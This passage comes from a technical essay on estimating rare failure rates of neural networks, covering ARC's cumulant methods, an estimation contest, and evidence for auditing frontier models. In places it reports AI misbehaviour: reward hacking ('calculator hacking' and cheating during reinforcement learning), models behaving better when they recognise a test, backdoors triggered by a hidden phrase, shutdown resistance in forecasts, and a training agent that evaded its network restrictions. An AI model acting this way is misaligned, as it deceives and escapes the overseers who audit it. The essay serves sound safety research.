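With K = 2, we need only means, variances and covariances. After the first ReLU, each value has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and the covariance is zero because the inputs are independent. The difference therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.682, or a standard deviation of 0.826.

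We now treat the difference as a bell curve. If a bell curve has mean m and standard deviation s, its average after ReLU is

m × A + s × B

where A is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of m/s, and B is the curve's height at m/s. Here m is 0 and B is 0.399, so the estimate is 0.826 × 0.399, or 0.329.

The exact answer is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The difference does not follow a bell curve, because it is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

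Two neurons are far too few for this method. Suppose instead that 256 inputs each pass through a ReLU, and the last neuron adds half of the results and subtracts the other half, with weights that keep the variance at 0.682. The fourth cumulant is 128 times smaller than with two neurons, and including it changes the estimate by only about 0.0001.

With K = 1, the algorithm keeps only the means and one average variance per layer. With K = 2, it keeps every covariance and takes about 7n³L arithmetic operations. A single run of the network takes about 2n²L, so the K = 2 calculation takes as many operations as about 3.5n runs, or about 900 runs at a width of 256.

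### What the theorems guarantee

Keeping cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error of order 1/nᴷ, so a higher K is more accurate, but the computing time grows like nᴷ⁺¹. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants that reduces the growth in computing time to nᴷ.

Let ε² be the squared error the user will accept, and let n be the network's width. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes time of order n², so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm also takes time of this order, and that their compact algorithm is faster by a factor of n, taking time of order n/ε².

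The faster result holds for a fixed depth when ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, as long as ε does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The proofs also require polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to it.

Both theorems describe the average squared error over random networks as the width grows. They don't specify how wide a network has to be, and the error can still be large on a small share of networks.

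### Accuracy at a width of 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. At a width of 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of about ten million. In some cases they reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

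The advantage was around a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the method did worse than sampling when K was 4. The method also gave poor results on narrow networks, and raising K could make those results worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured in actual time, the method often lost to sampling, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to inefficient code.

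The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's total exceeded 3, so the average became the probability of a rare event. The K = 3 calculation took about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Its typical relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, which is about 100 times rarer than one in 5,695.

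Sampling doesn't work at that level because 5,695 runs almost always miss the event, giving an estimate of zero, and a single occurrence makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The calculation still beat every alternative tested down to probabilities almost 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Fitting a bell curve to the neuron's total and reading off its tail gave worse estimates, mostly because a bell curve is symmetric and so leaves out the third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness. However, this test only covers unusually large values in a smooth distribution. A failure that a developer or attacker has hidden behind a particular phrase may not affect the shape of the rest of the curve.

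### Where depth causes trouble

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most

c_K × (L/n)ᴷ

where c_K is an unknown constant that depends only on K. Their measurements roughly fit this for the deeper networks. The table compares two depths at a width of 256, leaving out the constant.

| Order K | (L/n)ᴷ with 4 layers | (L/n)ᴷ with 32 layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 8 times |
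| 2 | 1/4,096 | 1/64 | 64 times |
| 3 | 1/262,144 | 1/512 | 512 times |
| 4 | 1/16,777,216 | 1/4,096 | 4,096 times |

Sampling has an error of 1/N at any depth. Going from 4 to 32 layers could therefore eliminate a large advantage over sampling, and the loss is greatest for the most accurate versions of the method. Because c_K may grow with K, the table can't show where sampling becomes more accurate than the method. Wu and colleagues believe that a sampling-free algorithm can avoid this dependence on depth, but they have not found one.

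### An open contest

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve the method in 2026. Entrants had to estimate the average output of every neuron in random ReLU networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). They could use up to 272 billion operations per network, enough to run it about 65,000 times. The reference answers came from running each network a billion times, according to AIcrowd's *ground truth* page.

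Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling.

Many of these methods used inputs selected more carefully than in plain sampling. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so an exact formula can account for the input's length, and only its direction has to vary. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published methods, describes two teams that independently chose the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions.

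Team Puffi combined sampling with calculation. They calculated the neurons' averages through layer 9 and compared them with the averages from their samples. If the samples' averages at layer 9 are slightly off, those at layer 32 are probably off in a related way, so the team used the difference at layer 9 to correct the final estimate.

The survey also gives a reason why cumulant methods struggled. At criticality, a small error in a neuron's mean neither grows nor fades from layer to layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The gain from the organizers' third-cumulant algorithm fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. However, the survey covers only published methods, and the leaders had published nothing when it appeared in August.

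*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a serious attempt to outperform sampling without using any samples. Calculating the third cumulants exactly would have needed 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire compute budget, so Pepper tracked a smaller set of numbers and trained a program to correct them. The method's squared error was still about four times that of well-chosen samples using the same number of operations.

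The contest asked whether anyone could predict a network's average activations from its weights more accurately than by sampling, which means running the network many times. Pepper's answer was "no, not yet". When Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, a similar version of the program had less than a quarter of sampling's error, so the main problem was mistakes carried over from earlier layers.

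The second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, a size AIcrowd chose partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. The networks' depth-to-width ratio is 1/64, which matches ARC's four-layer test and is one-eighth of the first phase's ratio. The budget again allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs.

At this shape, calculation did much better than sampling. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* reports an entry based on the third cumulant that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on the public leaderboard in September. The score combined accuracy with the amount of compute used. ARC's published K = 3 algorithm would have used 3.7 times the compute budget. 504aldo, working alone with Anthropic's Claude writing the code, reduced this to a quarter of the budget, partly by compressing the contributions of earlier layers.

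504aldo also found that part of the fourth cumulant was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. Estimating that part from the covariances roughly halved the error with almost no extra computation. Nobody has explained why the relation holds, and 504aldo fitted the constants to eight of the public networks, so the method is not derived purely from the weights.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that even the much simpler K = 2 calculation, covariance propagation, was more accurate than sampling at this shape. An improved form of sampling had 2.65 times the calculation's squared error, despite using more computing power. A mixture of 75% calculation and 25% sampling reduced the squared error by about 25% compared with the calculation alone, because the two methods' errors were almost unrelated and partly canceled out.

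The change between the two phases fits the conjecture that the ratio of depth to width limits the method. It isn't a clean test of the conjecture, because the organizers also changed the rules and entrants had more time to improve their programs. By a simple count of layers, GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 have ratios of about 1/120, which is even better for the method. A frontier model's ratio may therefore be less of a problem than its weights, which are no longer random after training.

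### What training hides from the calculation

Cumulant propagation works in a random network because relations among many neurons at once are weak enough to ignore. Training can make a few of these relations strong, since a useful computation often depends on several signals occurring together.

Suppose three signals are each +1 or −1, and the third is always the product of the other two. Each signal has a mean of zero, and each pair is uncorrelated, so a K = 2 calculation can't distinguish them from three independent signals. Independent signals would all be −1 in one case out of eight, but these never are, because the third is +1 whenever the first two are −1.

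The same construction works with 20 signals if the last is the product of the other 19. Any 19 of them are independent, so every cumulant below order 20 is what it would be if all 20 were independent. An algorithm could detect the relation only by examining cumulants of order 20, and a layer with 1,000 neurons has about 10⁴¹ groups of 20.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method does not carry over to trained networks because of this kind of structure. It proposes giving the algorithm "advice", extra information about which high-order relations to track. In the example, the advice would identify the one group of 20 that matters. A program would update the advice after every training step as the network changes.

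ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, which proves the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are the first case because training starts from a random network. The update after each training step would be the inductive step, and ARC doesn't have it yet.

In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They calculated the loss from the weights of both networks, rather than measuring it on samples, and adjusted the narrower network to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with similar computing power. They suggest that the calculation may have become less reliable as the narrower network moved away from its random starting weights.

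### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind the plan. Under this conjecture, every network design has an estimator that works for any set of weights, given a suitable explanation of them. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights. The estimator may take as long as running the network on 1/ε² samples, and its squared error must be no larger than sampling's.

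The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure. Suppose the network is run on 100 inputs out of an astronomically large number and outputs 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimated average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only those 100 inputs unless there is a reason to assume something about the others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

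To keep the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The conjecture requires only that a method match sampling, because some networks contain real randomness that no method can shortcut. ARC expects a method that matches sampling in the worst case to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to use. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

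But this estimate depends completely on the explanation. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check its explanation. In the version of the principle meant for practical use, a second program monitors the training run and builds the explanation as the weights change. The guarantee covers the average result over random training runs.

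That program would take about as long as the training itself, but ARC considers the extra time well worth spending to avoid a catastrophe. The final weights might therefore not be enough for an outside auditor, who would also need a record of the training run or would have to trust the developer's explanation.

ARC has made some progress on a very simple trained network. It has one extremely wide hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output weights. Even here, training can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones, so cumulant propagation can fail. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and supplies the polynomial's coefficients as advice. Calculating the average from those coefficients requires summing an infinite series, for which ARC had only a partial solution in 2025.

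ARC later proposed describing the trained weights as a random draw from a distribution with more structure than the bell curve. The same method could then treat whatever that structure doesn't capture as random. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated, because a network might first scramble its weights with a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The structure would then be in the scrambled result and not in the weights.

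### Rare outputs of small language models

Trained transformers are the harder test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had already estimated how often small transformers would output a particular unlikely token on inputs from distributions they had specified exactly.

Researchers have compared two ways to estimate the probability that a model outputs a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, runs the model on them, and corrects the estimate for having chosen them deliberately. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values or output scores, and uses that distribution to estimate the chance of values that never appeared. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

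For trained language models, the more successful method still depended on a search to find inputs that produce the rare output. If a harmful response requires a password that the search can't guess, an auditor's estimate of its probability will be much too low.

### From Gaussian inputs to real text

All the calculations for random networks start from inputs with a known formula. Nobody has such a formula for the requests that people send to a language model. Wu and colleagues list this and trained networks as open problems. They point to board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where people can specify the inputs exactly. An auditor might generate the prompts with another language model, but then the calculation would have to go through that model too.

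The calculation also needs an exact definition of the failure. For a random network, the failure was a neuron's value exceeding 3. For a frontier model, ARC imagines a detector made of other AI models that labels each response as catastrophic or not. The estimate would then be the probability that the detector labels a response catastrophic. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

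Transformers add difficulties even before training. ARC asks whether its methods can work for random transformers, and it expects networks that reuse the same weights at every step to be much harder. A language model reuses its weights for each new token it writes, so a calculation about a long answer would have to follow the distribution through thousands of repetitions.

ARC's main reply to such doubts is that it always meant random networks to be only a starting point. It acknowledges that it is far from applying the method to frontier models. It also does not expect people to understand the explanations, which could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. An auditor would get a number from them, such as the probability of a catastrophic response, without necessarily learning what causes it.

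## What can an audit of a frontier model rely on?

Nobody can yet calculate from a frontier model's weights how often it will fail. Auditors therefore run the model on chosen inputs and count the failures. If they find none, they still have to work out how common failures could be.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through N trials without a failure is

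(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this leaves

p ≤ 3/N, with 95% confidence

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure probability p could still be as high as 0.0003. At that rate, a billion uses of the model would produce about 300,000 failures. To show that a billion uses would produce at most one failure on average, an auditor would need three billion clean trials.

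This formula does not include the model's width. Width could help only by giving the auditor a reason to count tests of one model as evidence about another. If a theorem guaranteed that a large model fails at most twice as often as a small one, ten million trials of the small model without a failure would let the auditor bound the large model's failure rate at six in ten million. The theorems and experiments on wide networks concern average gaps and typical predictions, so they give no such guarantee for rare failures.

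Independence matters because repeated answers to the same prompts can miss failures on other prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. An auditor who collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 answers but a 37% chance of seeing no failures. With one answer to each of 10,000 different prompts, the auditor would see about 100 failures.

The limit also holds only for inputs like those in the test. If 1% of real requests resemble no test prompt, the model could fail on every one of them and still show no failures in the 10,000 trials. That would be ten million failures in a billion uses.

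### Replaying real conversations

Auditors can make test inputs realistic by reusing real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader labelled the replies, and the researchers used the share of bad ones to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

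When the real rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release in the GPT-5 series, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. Tests using prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble in the past got it right only 54% of the time.

Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, and overall they were no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If so, a larger sample would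 have reduced the statistical uncertainty without correcting most of the error.

Realistic inputs also make it harder for a model to recognize a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to 5.4%. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, 3/N is not an upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use.

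Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on recent private data. For 64% of model pairs, they correctly predicted which model would misbehave more often, which is only slightly better than chance.

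Replaying conversations does not solve the problem of rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The simulation would have about a 10% chance of including one.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

An auditor may be able to learn more from a clean test than that it found no failures. Each prompt has some probability of producing a failure, even if the model's one recorded answer was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. An auditor can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt. For one specific harmful answer, the auditor can calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities.

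Larger collections of prompts tend to contain worse ones, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst elicitation probability often grows in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

for some constants c and k, which they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

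For example, suppose −log Q is 8 for n = 100 and 4 for n = 1,000, using natural logarithms. Each tenfold increase in n halves −log Q, so it should be 2 for n = 10,000 and 1 for n = 100,000. The four corresponding values of Q are 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%. A developer whose worst test prompt out of 1,000 succeeds about 2% of the time can therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that succeeds more than a third of the time.

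Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

| Forecast of | Average error of their method | Average error of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
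| Share of prompts above a set threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The simpler method transforms all the elicitation probabilities and fits a bell curve to them, instead of focusing on the highest ones. It underestimated the figure for the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

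The average error was 50-fold, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling complete answers and counting those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The typical error was about 1.5-fold. They also forecast whether, across 100,000 different sets of instructions, a model would choose options such as resisting a shutdown. The error in the worst probability averaged 0.05.

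The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained, but going from 10,000 trials to a billion uses would be a 100,000-fold extension. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The method also needs the test to contain some sign of the misbehavior. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password, ordinary prompts have almost the same elicitation probabilities as they would in a model with no such password.

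### Where frontier models depart from the theory

Width theory could still help an auditor if it described frontier models well enough to connect them with smaller ones. Frontier models differ from the networks in the theorems in several ways, and the evidence on how much these differences matter is uneven.

The law of large numbers is less helpful for mixture-of-experts models because there are few experts to average over, and these models can switch a token abruptly from one expert to another. Their loss may still be predictable, since Bu and colleagues forecast it accurately for MAI-Base-2, which uses less than 3% of its parameters on any one token. But the forecast does not show whether a smaller model of this kind would fail on the same prompts as a larger one.

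Most of the theorems hold depth fixed while width grows, but developers usually increase width, depth and the amount of data together. In random ReLU networks without residual connections, extra depth can cancel all the benefit of extra width. Trained transformers with residual connections do better, since the loss curves of Cerebras's models coincided after rescaling even though all three grew together. The evidence is less favorable for single abilities. In Zhao and colleagues' counting experiments, one-layer models failed on long sequences at every width, while deeper ones could succeed.

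Model behavior is known to be harder to predict when training data is repeated, since even wide image networks still differed in their predictions for images they had seen many times. The loss forecast for MAI-Base-2 worked despite some repetition, but only with matching repetition in the smaller models. An auditor should ask how often the developer repeated data at each model size.

The theory fits reinforcement learning after pretraining less well. The theorems describe training on examples that don't depend on the network, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts, and whatever earns a reward becomes more common in later ones. If a model happens to find a way to cheat early in a run, it will cheat more as training continues, so a small difference between two runs can grow. Deng and colleagues found that cheating started at quite different times in different runs,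 but they did not vary width alone, so their experiments don't show whether greater width would reduce the variation.

### What a developer could hand over

Auditors could use some of the regularities in training if developers gave them the right records, most obviously the loss curves of the main model and of a "ladder" of smaller models trained in the same way. An auditor can then check whether the main run followed the common curve and ask about any departure.

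OpenAI has decided to publish one record of this type, showing how its models' perplexity has changed over time (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4. OpenAI proposes to use it, along with other tests, to judge when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. That is a sensible use of an average, but without the smaller models' curves, an auditor could not tell whether a given perplexity is what the training recipe should have produced.

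The ladder is hard to interpret without the scaling rules. These include how the starting weights and learning rates change with width, how many tokens per parameter each model received, and how the learning rate fell during training. If the developer used muP and kept the other ratios constant, a departure from the common curve suggests a fault. Otherwise, the curves may differ for harmless reasons, as they did for Llama 2.

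Repeating training with different seeds would show how much a behavior depends on the seed. The reasoning behind 3/N applies to training runs as well as prompts. If ten small models trained from different seeds all lack some dangerous ability, up to 26% of models trained this way could still have it, at 95% confidence. (The 3/N approximation gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few runs.) Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without the ability appearing. If each run costs 1/300 as much as the main run, all 59 cost about a fifth as much.

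Even 59 small runs would show only how small models behave, and a larger model may have a much better chance of learning the ability. Developers could instead repeat only the last stage of training on the full-sized model. This costs much less than repeating pretraining and requires no assumption about how behavior changes with size. It also matches what auditors often face, when a developer updates the final stage and releases the result. But it would not reveal differences between pretraining runs, which had the larger effect on jailbreak failures in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

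Access to the weights gives an auditor the most direct evidence about the model that people will use. The auditor can calculate token probabilities for Jones and colleagues' forecasts, search for inputs that trigger a failure, and fine-tune away the model's refusals to see what it can do. Auditors may later be able to estimate failure rates from the weights without running the model, but so far this has worked only for random networks and some very simple trained ones.

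### What current rules and proposals ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) concentrates on evaluating the finished model. Developers who sign it must test the model with up-to-date methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behavior, and estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk. The estimates may be numbers or words such as "moderate". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signing is optional because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

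The Code also normally requires the involvement of outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the access they should receive, which includes the model's internal activity, gradients, logits and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safety measures. This access is enough for many of the tests that the weights would allow, including forecasts based on token probabilities.

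Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples help a reader understand a test, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate with much precision, since five clean ones are compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

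The table compares the records discussed above with what the Code provides for.

| Record | What an auditor could check | In the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves from a ladder of models | Whether the main run went as planned | Not mentioned in the measures on risk analysis and model reports |
| Scaling rules | Whether the smaller models are comparable | A high-level description of the training method |
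| Repeated training runs | How much a behavior depends on luck | Not mentioned in those measures |
| Weights or similar access | What this model does on inputs the auditor chooses | Access to internal activity, gradients and logits |

The Code does mention scaling laws, but as an example of information that could change the overall risk landscape, when they point to new ways of making models more capable.

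Two of the Code's other provisions matter more for predictability. Developers must add a safety margin to their risk assessments, and the margin must reflect uncertainties such as how accurate similar past assessments were. Williams and colleagues' comparison of forecasts with real rates provides this kind of record. For calculator hacking, the margin would have needed to exceed a factor of 20 to cover the forecast's error.

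The second provision requires a developer to revise the report if the case for the model's safety has materially weakened, for example because further training has changed its behavior. The evidence on seeds suggests that developers who repeat the final stage of training with a new seed should test whether the model's behavior has changed, even if they see no reason to expect a change.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation that covers training as well as the finished model. Developers would produce it before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally it would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those industries is difficult, because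 new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Reinforcement learning is also the stage of training where width theory currently has the least to offer.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from research to release, which a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes in detail. During research, OpenAI isolates frontier models from the internet and monitors everything they do, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Before employees use a model outside this isolation, OpenAI tests the model's behavior, partly by replaying records of real work with the company's coding assistant. Outside organizations also test the most capable models before public release.

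Containment and monitoring reduce the need for prediction, because a monitor can catch a failure that nobody forecast. On September 20, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for two and a half hours. An auditor has to estimate how often the monitor misses a failure and how much damage a model could do before someone stops it. The 3/N limit also applies to the monitor's misses.

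Outside assessors are also gaining closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organizations to evaluate its models and safeguards in a secure environment inside the company. Assessors with this access could examine loss curves and repeated runs without the developer having to publish them. OpenAI has also backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

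### Can a theory of averages help an auditor?

Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, to make AI safer. They argue that some regulation will probably be necessary and that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. A good theory would identify the quantities that matter in large models. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network uses.

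Skeptics in AI safety reply that such a theory cannot reveal the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone support a rigorous audit of it. They think it has mostly explained facts researchers already knew. They accept muP as a practical success but point out that engineers could have reached similar rules through experiments or simple models.

The strength of each argument depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose two models come from the same recipe, but someone added a few thousand documents to one model's training data so that it leaks private information when it sees a certain phrase. The two models could have the same loss curve, the same statistics in every layer and nearly the same answers to ordinary prompts. A theory of those quantities would give the same forecast for both. The skeptics are right when the auditor wants to find this kind of hidden behavior, because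 even a more precise forecast of those quantities would not show how each model responds to the phrase.

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that a training run followed the planned recipe without serious faults. The loss curve is good evidence about that claim, which concerns one particular run. Bergsma and colleagues compared a run's loss curve with a smaller model's and traced a numerical error to a point long before the loss visibly rose. Auditors are supposed to verify developers' claims about their practices as well as test their models, so the skeptics' objection applies to only part of an audit.

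Theories of averages can also apply to particular networks, because some quantities in a very wide network are nearly the same for every seed. The Alignment Research Center's method starts from the theory of wide random networks and produces an estimate for one given set of weights. The method might someday work for trained models, so it is too early to rule out the theory as an auditing tool. But Simon and colleagues' hopes for oversight and control depend on this kind of progress, which better predictions of the loss would not provide.

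Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to guarantees about the worst case. They also want the theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about what it cannot describe. A developer following that advice in a safety case would cite a well-behaved loss curve as evidence about the training run, and would need separate evidence that the model has no hidden trigger.
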